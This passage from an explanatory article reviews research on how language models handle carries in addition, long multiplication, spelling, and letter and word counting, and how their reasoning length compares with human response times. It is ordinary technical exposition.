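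Baeumel and colleagues also tested the rule by intervening on neurons in Gemma-2-9B that they had identified as handling the tens digit. They copied these neurons' activity from sums like 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry, into sums like 347 + 231, where they don't. The probability of the correct first digit (here 5) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the next digit up (6) rose by 48.8. So these neurons also affect whether the model adds a carry to the hundreds.

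Sums of several numbers are harder because the carries can be larger. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3, depending on the ones. With four numbers, the carry depends on the ones for 9 of the 37 possible totals of the tens digits. The predicted accuracy for the first digit is 97.4% with two numbers, 87.8% with four and 54.0% with eleven. The accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma models was close to these predictions, but fell below them with eight numbers or more.

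The predictions wrongly treat every total as equally likely. Two random digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases, not one in 19, so the corrected prediction for two numbers is about 95%. Gemma-2-9B got 98.8% of first digits right, which is higher than both the original prediction and the corrected one.

Llama 3 reads and writes three digits as one token, and the 8B version had almost no trouble with three-digit sums. The problem came back with six-digit numbers, at the boundary between the answer's two tokens. Even the 70B version got the thousands digit right in 48% of sums where a carry from the tens passed through the hundreds, compared with 67% where the hundreds produced a carry by themselves and 79% where there was no carry.

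### Carries in larger models

Leading models from 2025 made similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Even with that instruction, a reasoning model may work through some steps before it replies, so these results don't cleanly measure silent computation.

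Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9% of Claude's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini's. In a close carry error, a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or it adds up to 10 and the model doesn't carry. For example, the tens column of 147 + 255 adds up to 10 with the carry from the ones column, so a model that failed to carry again would start its answer with 3 instead of 4. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by one or more digits. Most of Claude's mistakes were close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini mainly misaligned the numbers.

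Both mistakes look like ones that children make, but the models' carrying errors were concentrated in columns that add up to 9 or 10. This suggests that the models misjudge whether there is a carry, rather than simply forgetting to write one down. A child who forgets to carry should forget about as often when a column adds up to 14 as when it adds up to 10.

Misalignment of digits seems to depend partly on how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three from the left, so a long number can end in a leftover token of one or two digits. It was noticeably more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three. A person who writes numbers in columns has no reason to find 60 digits easier than 59.

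The close carry errors were roughly independent, so a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability p should get a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues checked this on sums with 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and found that the position of the first error fitted this pattern well, though not perfectly. A model that gets 2% of close carries wrong would fail on about a quarter of these sums.

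Newer models do far better when they can write out the calculation. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and missed only sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Few people could add two 1,000-digit numbers by hand without a mistake.

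Models are weaker when they have to answer without writing out their reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models this way. After seeing ten solved examples, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit products right, but it solved almost none of the problems with five to seven nested operations. The tests included models up to GPT-5.5, so newer ones may do better.

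A model can also run code, much as a person can use a calculator. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly always right when it had a code tool. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

### Why long multiplication is hard to learn

Multiplication is harder than addition because a single digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. For 27 × 38:

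- Ones: 7 × 8 = 56. Write 6 and carry 5.
- Tens: (2 × 8) + (7 × 3) + 5 = 42. Write 2 and carry 4.
- Hundreds: (2 × 3) + 4 = 10. Write 10.

The answer is 1,026. Its last digit depends on only one pair of input digits, and its size depends mostly on the leading input digits. Its middle digits depend on nearly all the input digits.

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers with three to five digits. The models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%. The researchers also calculated how well each digit of the answer could be predicted from only a few digits of the question. The models first learned the digits that were easy to predict this way, and used more of the question only as training went on.

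Deng and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that models learn only increasingly complicated links between symbols, not an algorithm for multiplication. Accuracy shows the order in which a model learns the digits, but a model that eventually used every relevant digit and was always right might well have learned a procedure. We would have to examine the model's internal computations to find out whether it had.

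In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers and examined its inner workings. After ordinary training, which shows the network only questions and answers, it got about 81% of individual digits right but solved only about 1% of the problems. It never learned the middle digits, and a 12-layer network did no better. Both networks wrote the ones digit first, as a child would, so the order of writing can't fully explain the failure.

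The researchers then trained the same small network on examples that at first included all the written steps. They removed a few more steps at each stage of training, until only the question and the answer were left. The network then solved every test problem without writing any steps. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at earlier tokens, and its second layer retrieved the products needed for the next digit. A probe could recover the running total for each column, such as the 42 in the example above, much more accurately than in the network that had failed.

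Bai and colleagues tested whether the network had failed because it lacked the running total. They repeated the ordinary training but also rewarded the network for representing that total correctly, and it then got 99% of the problems right. They acknowledge that this solution is specific to multiplication, since someone has to know which intermediate value to teach.

The networks that succeeded had the same architecture as the small one that failed, so the training must have made the difference. In its account of this research, the University of Chicago nevertheless attributes the failure partly to an architecture that can't store and retrieve intermediate results. Its claim that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication is no longer true of models that can write out their steps.

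*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the difficulty comes from writing numbers in a single line. When the products of the digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a network with just 321 parameters can learn to multiply. Setting out long multiplication in rows and columns helps children in the same way.

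Mistakes in multiplication also suggest that models use a different route from people. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems to solve without written steps. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. A person who misremembers 7 × 8 has no reason to make errors like this, but a model that separately tracks rough size and whether a number is odd or even might. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in models from Google and Meta, which got most of the problems wrong.

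### Writing out the steps

Writing out a calculation helps because the model can break a hard problem into easier ones. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) shows how a model could solve 7 × 26 even if it had never seen a one-digit number multiplied by a two-digit one. It would only need to know how to multiply single digits, multiply by 10 and add.

A model may multiply more accurately with a written method other than standard long multiplication. Deng and colleagues trained models to multiply using different methods. Accuracy was 73% with no written steps, 86% with long multiplication, 91% with repeated addition, 94% with the lattice method (which arranges the products of digits in a grid) and 98% with Egyptian multiplication (which works by doubling). More steps generally helped, but repeated addition was more accurate than long multiplication with the same number of steps,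 so the ease of each step also matters.

A model can still make a mistake within a written step. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-8B multiplying 62 by 79. The model correctly wrote the partial products, 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. This sum needs no carrying, and a child working column by column would only have had to add 5 and 4 to get the tens digit. More training fixed the mistake. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a much smaller model got all the single-digit products right but failed when it had to add as many as nine numbers in one step.

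### Does the model use the carries it writes?

A model could write "carry the 1" because worked examples include it, while getting the digits some other way. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, investigated this with Olmo-3-7B, whose developers released versions from successive stages of its later training. The supervised version learned to imitate example answers. The preference version also learned to favour answers that a judge rated more highly, and the final version then received rewards for answers that a program could check.

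Dalton gave these versions sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, with and without written reasoning. Written reasoning raised the final version's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. It made no statistically reliable difference to the accuracy of the other two, and the final version's gain was not reliably larger than the supervised version's.

Probes could detect carries in the activations, but not very well. At the end of the question, they correctly identified whether a column would receive a carry 71.1% of the time in the supervised version and 73.8% in the final one, compared with 57.3% for always giving the more common answer. Two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning, the probes did little or no better than that baseline.

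Dalton then tried to change the carries, using pairs of sums in which a column received a carry in only one of the two sums. The pairs were chosen so that changing the carry should change only one digit of the answer. A search procedure looked for the part of the activation that held the carry, and Dalton swapped the part it found between the two sums. The model gave exactly the predicted answer for one of the 64 pairs (1.6%) in the supervised version and eight (12.5%) in the final one. Replacing the whole activation at eight tokens just before the column's calculation never produced the predicted answer.

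So the probes detected information about carries, but Dalton couldn't show that the model used it. The carry may be spread over many tokens and layers, or these methods may have targeted the wrong place. The result is compatible with the intervention on Gemma-2-9B, which only had to shift the probability of one digit and involved no written steps. When a model has written down a carry, it may be able to recover the carry from the text even after someone changes an activation.

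Better evidence that the written steps matter comes from Dalton, who blocked the model's access to one step at a time and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the preference and final versions, steps that added a carry or picked out the digits for a column mattered more than steps that repeated the question or formatted the answer. Most of the effect was on the steps immediately afterwards.

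When the model had to write a new continuation, hiding the step that added a carry did little more damage than hiding a random step. The carry usually appeared in the previous step too. Hiding both steps reduced the final version's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while hiding a random pair reduced it to 78.6%. But the damage wasn't limited to the column that needed the carry, so losing the carry can't explain all of it.

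Dalton also gave each version reasoning that another version had written. All three were more accurate with the final version's reasoning than with reasoning from the other two, and they did about equally well when given the same text. The later training had apparently improved the reasoning the model wrote more than its ability to use written reasoning.

Bad reasoning also had a strong effect. For ten sums, the supervised version had written reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, although both it and the final version could answer correctly without any reasoning. When Dalton gave both versions this faulty reasoning, the supervised version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times. Written reasoning clearly influences the answer, but the model could be copying the result at the end rather than calculating from each step.

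Another test cut off the models' reasoning at different points and made them answer immediately. They could often answer correctly before any reasoning, did much worse after the first few steps, and recovered near the end. Dalton warns that the drop doesn't show that the models had lost the answer, since a half-finished calculation may make them more likely to give one of its partial results.

The study covers only one small model. The final version often failed to stop writing on six-digit sums, and most of the analysis leaves those attempts out. The training stages differed in both data and methods, so comparing them can't show which caused the changes. The effect of carrying in addition was clearer than the effect of borrowing in subtraction.

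### How close is this to the schoolbook method?

A child adding in columns needs to look at only two digits and a carry at a time. Mohsenvand built a system that makes a language model work this way. Software gives a small Qwen model three cells of a sheet and nothing else, the model returns the digit, the carry and the next operation, and the software moves on. Across all the system's operations there are only 2,446 possible inputs, so Mohsenvand could check every one. The model got 12 of them right before special training and all of them right afterwards. The trained model also solved all 220 problems in the comparison with larger models.

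Mohsenvand proved that a model which passes this check will be right at every length, provided the software works correctly. The proof doesn't apply to ordinary written reasoning, in which the model can see everything it has written so far, and Mohsenvand also proved that no finite number of tests can give the same guarantee there. A long run of correct sums is therefore good evidence that a model is reliable, but it can't prove that the model treats each column separately, as the schoolbook method does.

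Children who add in columns write the answer from right to left. When Dalton asked the final version of Olmo to give the digits in that order, its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 85.9% in the usual left-to-right order. The two groups of sums were different and the right-to-left format was unfamiliar, so the order alone may not explain the gap.

Writing out a calculation brings a model closer to the schoolbook method. The model can work through the columns in the right order, write down the carries and use what it has written in later steps, so its written steps may follow the same procedure as a child's. It still has to work out each step internally, perhaps by combining a rough estimate with the last digit, as Claude does with 36 + 59.

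## How does a model spell a word or count its letters?

Grouping letters into tokens makes it harder for a model to spell words and count their letters, just as grouping digits makes long sums harder. GPT-4's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, turns "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The ID number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's, so the model has to learn this, much as it learns that a berry is a fruit.

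The model also has to learn a word's spelling many times over, because the way the word is split into tokens changes with capital letters and with the character in front of it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing "strawberry" that together use 22 different tokens. The word "apple" appears 11 times in GPT-4's vocabulary, in forms such as "Apple" and "APPLE". At the start of training, these tokens are no more alike to the model than any other 11.

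### Where a model's knowledge of letters comes from

Developers don't normally give a model the spelling of its tokens, yet models learn a good deal about it. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) measured this with a probe on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before any layer has changed them. The probe classified tokens by whether they contained a particular letter, such as e. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so the researchers made sure that the tokens with the letter were not longer, on average, than those without it.

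The probe scored 84.0% on GPT-J, one of the models in the studies of addition, and 66.7% on a much smaller model that Sato and Sasano trained themselves. On the smaller model, it scored 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

Because they trained their own model, they could change the text it learned from. In one version, they replaced each token with the same random string every time, so "she" always became "wij". In another, they replaced every letter at random each time it appeared, so "she" became "xwe" in one place and "dmj" in another. They also compared an ordinary tokenizer, which can split words, with one that treats each whole word as a token.

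| Training text | Ordinary tokenizer | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Same random string for a token every time | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| New random letters every time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The whole-word results are the easiest to interpret because, when each word is a single token, the model can learn about its letters only from how people use the word. Words that begin with "sl", such as "slip", "slide" and "slope", often have related meanings, and words that end in "-ly" are mostly adverbs. Random strings remove these links, and the probe then does no better than guessing.

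The 58.2% figure is more surprising, because text made of random letters has no spelling to learn. The information must come from the tokenizer, which starts with single letters and joins neighbouring pieces by following a fixed list of rules in order. If the text contains "abcd" and the rule for joining b and c comes before the rule for c and d, the tokenizer may produce "a" and "bcd". With the rules in the opposite order, it may produce "ab" and "cd". Because the letters affect which tokens appear side by side, a model that learns which tokens tend to follow which also picks up clues about their letters. Sato and Sasano checked this with a simplified tokenizer. The probe scored 62.4% on a model trained on the resulting gibberish, but only 50.1% after they swapped each token for a random one of the same length.

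Real English provides further clues, because its spelling limits which letters can follow which. For example, "ck" rarely begins a word and usually comes after a short vowel. Sato and Sasano trained another model with a tokenizer that cuts words every three letters, so that "enterprise" becomes "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe could do no more than guess the letters of tokens at the start of a word, but it scored 80.3% on later tokens, where the preceding letters narrow down the possibilities.

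Sato and Sasano didn't remove texts that state spellings, such as word lists, so the model may have learned some letters from those. It's also unclear whether GPT-J gained its better knowledge in the same ways as the small model. But the results show that a model can learn something about letters without receiving them, which children don't have to do.

### Spelling a word one letter at a time

Many models can use this patchy knowledge to spell a token correctly. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models of about 7 billion parameters a few examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", and then a new token of at least five letters to spell. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of the tokens perfectly, and Amber, the weakest, spelled 58.9%. All four nearly always got the first letter right and made more mistakes on later ones.

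Hiraoka and Inui then used probes to look for the letters inside the models. A probe on the embeddings could identify a token's first letter more than 80% of the time in three of the models, but it did worse with each later letter. They also probed the activations in later layers as the model spelled. For the third letter of "token", for instance, they used the activations when the model had read "t o" and was about to write "k". Accuracy was fair in the early layers, dropped in the middle, and then rose sharply until the probes were almost always right in the last layers. In Llama 3 8B, the rise came slightly before the halfway point.

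The high accuracy at the end is unsurprising, since the model is about to write that letter. But the sharp rise earlier suggests that the model retrieves or assembles each letter when it needs it.

The probe's result shows that letter information is hard to read from the input embeddings, but the information may still be there in another form. The probe had to identify letters in new tokens, so it could succeed only if the model represents a letter in a similar way across many tokens. Because every token has its own embedding, a later layer could in principle use it to look up the token's whole spelling, as a person looks up a phone number by name.

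*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model stores with a word from what it works out when asked. The researchers tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They put each word in a sentence with no question about it, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence', and trained probes on the word's own tokens. In all 16 models, the probes recovered some information about the first, last and most frequent letters. About 70% of what they recovered about the last letter was already in the embedding.

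When the prompt asked for a word's last letter, more information about that letter appeared in the later layers, at the point where the model had to answer. This increase was larger in larger models, and asking about some other property of the word contributed very little to it. The probes couldn't read a word's length from its tokens, beyond what could be inferred from its letters, but they could read it at the answer once the prompt had asked for it. Acharya and colleagues don't know whether the later layers calculate something new or just convert existing information into a form that a simple probe can read.

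If a model assembles words one letter at a time, that would help explain why it can spell a word and still fail to reverse it. When it spells "wheat" forwards, each letter helps it predict the next. To spell the word backwards, it has to produce the last letter before it has written any of the others. Training text presumably also contains far more forward spellings than backward ones, the same sort of imbalance that produces the reversal curse. Rabe and colleagues asked a model with about 800 million parameters to reverse 100 words. It got none right and consistently gave the ordinary spelling instead.

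People find backward spelling harder too, but most adults can reverse "wheat" by saying the letters to themselves and working back from the end. A model can do something similar by writing the letters out first.

### Counting letters in one forward pass

To count the r's in "strawberry", the model has to retrieve the word's letters, compare each one with r and keep a total. If it answers immediately, it must do all of this in one forward pass.

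Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested this in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The right answers to their 10,000 questions were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would give 33%. Most of the models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Versions further trained to follow instructions did little better, at around 40%, and mostly answered 1 or 2.

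The right count nevertheless seemed to be available inside the models. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter. At the last token of the word, these probes identified the count more than 80% of the time in most layers. They worked whether the model's answer was right or wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

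The researchers then converted the activations at each layer directly into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. On the questions the model got wrong, the final layers widened the gap between the wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30%. Datta and colleagues conclude that models often work out the correct count, but a few late components then suppress it.

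### Do late layers really suppress the right count?

The widening gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Datta and colleagues averaged it over about 100 questions, all of which the model got wrong. For the model to give a wrong answer, that answer must end up more probable than the right one. Early on, neither number is likely to have much probability, because the model isn't yet on course to output a number at all. So the gap would have to widen at some point, even if the model had no usable count and defaulted to 1 near the end.

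To show that the late components suppress the right count, researchers would need to switch them off and see whether that count appears. Datta and colleagues don't report such a test. They did copy activity from one prompt into another, and found that one component in Qwen's last layer made the right answer slightly less likely. This is some evidence of interference, but only from one component in one model.

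Another problem is that a probe can sometimes predict a letter count without any information about the count. A word needs to be fairly long to contain the same letter three times, so a probe that can detect long words will do better than chance. Datta and colleagues tested their probes on new words, which rules out memorised answers but not this shortcut.

Acharya and colleagues found that such shortcuts matter a great deal. In their first counting test, the probe beat predictions based only on simple properties of the question, such as the word's length, in 2 of 16 models. They then rebuilt the test so that the word's length, the number of repeated letters and the letter in question were of little help in predicting the count. The probe now beat the simple predictions in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 percentage points, so most of the models do contain some real information about letter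 counts. But about half of that information was still present when the prompt didn't ask for a count, so the probe was not just detecting a total that the model had calculated to answer the question.

They also gave each model three solved examples and compared its answers with the probe's. On the rebuilt tests, the probe was ahead by only 10 to 15 percentage points in both small and large models. Even this gap may exaggerate what the models fail to express, because the probe learned from hundreds of labelled examples.

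Models therefore have some information about letter counts that doesn't reach their answers, so a weaker form of the first half of Datta and colleagues' claim holds. The second half, that late layers override a count the model has already worked out, remains unproven for letters.

### Counting words instead of letters

Better evidence for suppression comes from a task with no hidden letters. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated the word ten times. Each "apple" was a separate token, so the model received every item it had to count. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

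In the three models that failed, probes could predict the number of repetitions very accurately, even in the layers where the wrong answer took over. But each extra "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, so the probes may have been detecting its length. Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to blocks of neurons about nine-tenths of the way through each model and then intervened on them.

Switching off the block in the 1B model never corrected a wrong answer. For lists of 9 to 11 words the model still answered 8, and for longer lists its answer changed from 8 to 16. But switching off the 3B model's block moved support towards the right answer at all six lengths tested, though the answer was usually still wrong. When Venkatesh instead replaced the block's output with its average from lists of different words, the answer was right for three lengths and off by one for the other three. That average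 may have brought in some information about counts from the other lists.

The errors depended on the format of the list, so a general inability to count can't explain them. The 3B model counted ten apples correctly when commas, new lines or vertical bars separated them. The 1B model got 8 for ten repetitions of "apple", "cat" or "the", but counted ten 1s or ten 0s correctly. These models seem to have learned something that makes them miscount some lists of repeated words, and in the 3B model, a late block contributes to the error. Something similar could happen with letters, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

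### Leading models and the strawberry question

By late 2025, the leading chatbots could say how many r's are in "strawberry", but they still made mistakes on close variants. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues got wrong answers from Claude 4.5, Gemini and ChatGPT running GPT-5 by making small changes to the question. Gemini made a mistake when the question included a misspelling with an extra r and a stray bracket. Made-up words also caused errors. Rabe and colleagues selected these from a few attempts, so the examples show that such errors were easy to find but not how common they were.

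One explanation is that developers had trained the models on the famous question. Rabe and colleagues present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence. An older thread on a Google developer forum, *How many rs in strawberrry*, also fits this explanation. Users reported that Gemini 2.0 models found three r's in the misspelled word, which has four, and one of the replies corrected the spelling without saying so. But the model may have overlooked the typo, as a person in a hurry might, without having memorised an answer.

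On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry". According to TechRadar (2026), users soon found that it failed on "cranberry". A model that had learned a general way to count letters should do about equally well on both words, so this failure is fairly good evidence that the improvement was specific to "strawberry".

Later models do well on the original question. In Opper's *How many r's in Strawberry?*, an informal poll by an AI company, 8 of 11 models answered correctly. In another Opper poll, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all got it right. Claude spelled out the word and gave the position of each r. It also mentioned that the question was famous as one that models get wrong, so its success on this word is weak evidence of how it would do on others.

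An older model was involved in a well-known failure in September 2026. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly, but said it had three e's and stuck to this when the user objected. The voice mode said it ran on GPT-6. Landymore reports that an OpenAI employee replied that it was using GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so here.

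In the most careful recent test, *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked open models how many letters a word has. The models had 2 to 32 billion parameters and are weaker than the leading ones. Without written reasoning, they were right 97.7% of the time when an English word was a single token, but only 46.2% of the time when it took six tokens or more. With written reasoning, they were right 100% of the time for single-token words and 75% for words of six tokens or more. In a typical mistake, Gemma 4 31B counted 11 letters instead of 10 in "undeclared", which it received as "unde", "cl" and "ared". Words with more tokens are usually longer as well, so the number of tokens may not explain the whole drop.

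Written reasoning didn't always help these models. When Qwen3.6-27B was shown four examples and then asked whether a string reads the same in both directions, it was right 95.2% of the time without written reasoning and 88.6% with it. The models did worst at copying out the text between two numbered character positions in a passage of several hundred words. The best model got this right 6.75% of the time. A person could do it by counting along the line with a finger, though they would find it tedious.

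The strongest models of late 2026 can very probably count the letters of ordinary words if they write out the steps. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 can add numbers with hundreds of digits in writing, and going through the ten letters of "strawberry" is much easier. There is far less evidence about what they can do silently. Anthropic's researchers have seen signs of Claude counting characters without writing anything, but these don't show how often it gets the right number. The polls and videos don't settle this either, because most of the models in them spelled the word out before answering.

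### A limit of input or a limit of reasoning?

Letter counting may be hard for models because their input doesn't show them the letters in a word. They would then be like a fluent English speaker who has never seen the language written down. If asked how many r's "strawberry" has, that person could only repeat what others had told them, and a wrong answer wouldn't show that they can't count. Another possibility is that models have the letters but can't count them properly.

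The best evidence for an input problem comes from strings of random letters. Larni and colleagues compared these with English words of the same length on several tasks. Tokenizers split random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 letters per token against 3.2 for English words, so the model's input represents the letters more directly. Most comparisons showed no reliable difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did. If reasoning were the only problem, the familiar words should have been at least as easy, because the steps are the same.

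Another way to test the input explanation is to give the model the letters, which Rabe and colleagues did with what they call spelling bee embeddings. They gave each possible character code its own list of numbers, adjusted each list to reflect the character's position in the token, and added up the lists for the token's first 16 codes. The model then started from the average of this total and the token's usual embedding. The change adds almost no computation when the model runs.

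Accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% on questions about how many times a letter occurs in a word, and from 10.3% to 16.2% on questions such as "What is the third letter of 'banana'?" The new model also correctly counted three r's in "strawberry", where the ordinary one counted two. Direct access to the letters therefore helped, but the new model still got most of the counting questions wrong and couldn't reverse a single word. These models had only about 800 million parameters, so a larger one might make better use of the letters.

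The new embeddings also made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text, by about as much as 8% more computing power would. About three-quarters of this improvement remained when each token received the spelling of another, randomly chosen token, so most of it must come from something other than the correct spellings.

Some models miscount letters even after spelling out a word. ChatGPT's voice mode did so just after listing all nine letters of "seventeen", and in Opper's poll, Llama 4 Scout spelled out "strawberry" and still counted two r's. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that kept a correct running count of the r's in "strawberry" but then gave the wrong total. As the written count got longer, the final answer rose to 6 and then 8.

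Their main experiments used a simpler task, in which a model had to report a value stated much earlier in the prompt. With 1,024 tokens of filler between mentions, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right. When the researchers repeated the correct value at intervals through the text, it got 399 right. The model could evidently report the value but failed to retrieve it from far back in the text. When a model counts letters correctly in writing and then gives the wrong total, the cause may be the same, and it is unrelated to how the tokenizer splits words.

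Both explanations are therefore partly right. A model that answers without spelling the word out has to recover the letters from what it has learned about the tokens and count them in the same forward pass, and it can fail at either. If it spells the word out first, each letter usually becomes a separate token. This largely removes the input problem, but the model can still misspell the word, miscount the letters or report the wrong total. Weak models still make these mistakes, while the leading models seem to make them rarely on ordinary words.

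Readers who miss the f in "of" also take in a common word as a unit, but they can find the letter by looking at the page again. The letters were never in a model's input, so it has to write them down from memory before it can count them one by one as a person would.

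## Do models and people find the same problems hard?

People usually take longer on harder problems. A model's response times indicate little about difficulty, but researchers can compare the number of tokens a reasoning model writes before answering with the number of seconds people need.

### Tokens and seconds

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven kinds. The models wrote longer reasoning for problems that took people longer. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took people the least time and drew the shortest reasoning from the models, while a set of visual puzzles called ARC took the most time and drew the longest reasoning. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first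 grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the size of the other experiments. Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words count as two kinds.

| Kind of problem | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits or in words | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
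| Relations, such as who is taller than whom | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgements about causes | 144 | 58 |

For the model DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between token count and human response time averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.97 when comparing the averages for each kind of problem. This higher figure is less informative because it rests on only seven points, and almost any measure of effort would separate a two-digit sum from a visual puzzle that can take minutes. A correlation of 0.57 means that token count accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times, which is a lot for a model that nobody trained to match them.

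The match extends to some questions without a single right answer. In *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, Davidson (2025) found that the reasoning effort of three leading models predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions. Both people and models put in more effort when important variables were held constant, presumably because the options were then more evenly matched.

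People and models can still answer such questions differently. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked how likely one statement was given another, such as how likely traffic was to be worse than usual if there was an accident on the highway. Across 210 items, people tended to take slightly longer over the ones they disagreed about. The researchers gave each item to eight reasoning models 30 times, and a model's answers almost never varied as much as people's. The models also avoided the middle of the scale, where people often put their answers.

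Reasoning models can write a great deal about very easy questions, so the length of their output doesn't always reflect difficulty. *S1-Bench* (2025) tested 28 of them on simple questions and found that they were inefficient and that how much they wrote didn't match how difficult they perceived a question to be.

### Does the model need the extra tokens?

Training could produce the match even if the model doesn't need to write more to solve harder problems. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, suggest that the training data pair harder problems with longer worked answers, so the model learns to write more when a problem looks hard. They varied how much reasoning gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote on six of the tasks, including a condition with none. Accuracy hardly changed on five of them.

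So the model could often have done without its written reasoning. That doesn't make the length arbitrary, since a person who checks an easy sum twice also takes longer without getting a better answer. Some evidence also suggests that models don't just copy the lengths of worked answers. Hu and Wang cite an experiment that trained models to imitate the written reasoning of other models. The imitators' reasoning looked much the same, but the correlation between its length and human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the originals. If the match with human times came from copying, imitation should have preserved it better.

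Hu and Wang tested whether the match between models and people depends on a model's effort setting. They ran gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version at low, medium and high effort. The correlations with human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and the model, but the average was nearly the same at all three settings. They conclude that training determines the match and that changing the effort setting later doesn't affect it.

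However, the settings barely changed how much the models wrote, with almost no change on arithmetic. Hu and Wang say in their methods section that an unchanged match would be uninformative in that case. They then conclude from the small change that the setting only caps the length of the reasoning. They may be right about the setting, but we still don't know whether the match would hold if reasoning effort changed substantially.

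Their arithmetic results are more useful. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without a carry, problems with two and three numbers, and problems with one-digit and two-digit numbers. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, and people were slower on it in every case. A carry reliably slowed people when the sum was written in digits but not when it was written in words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern.

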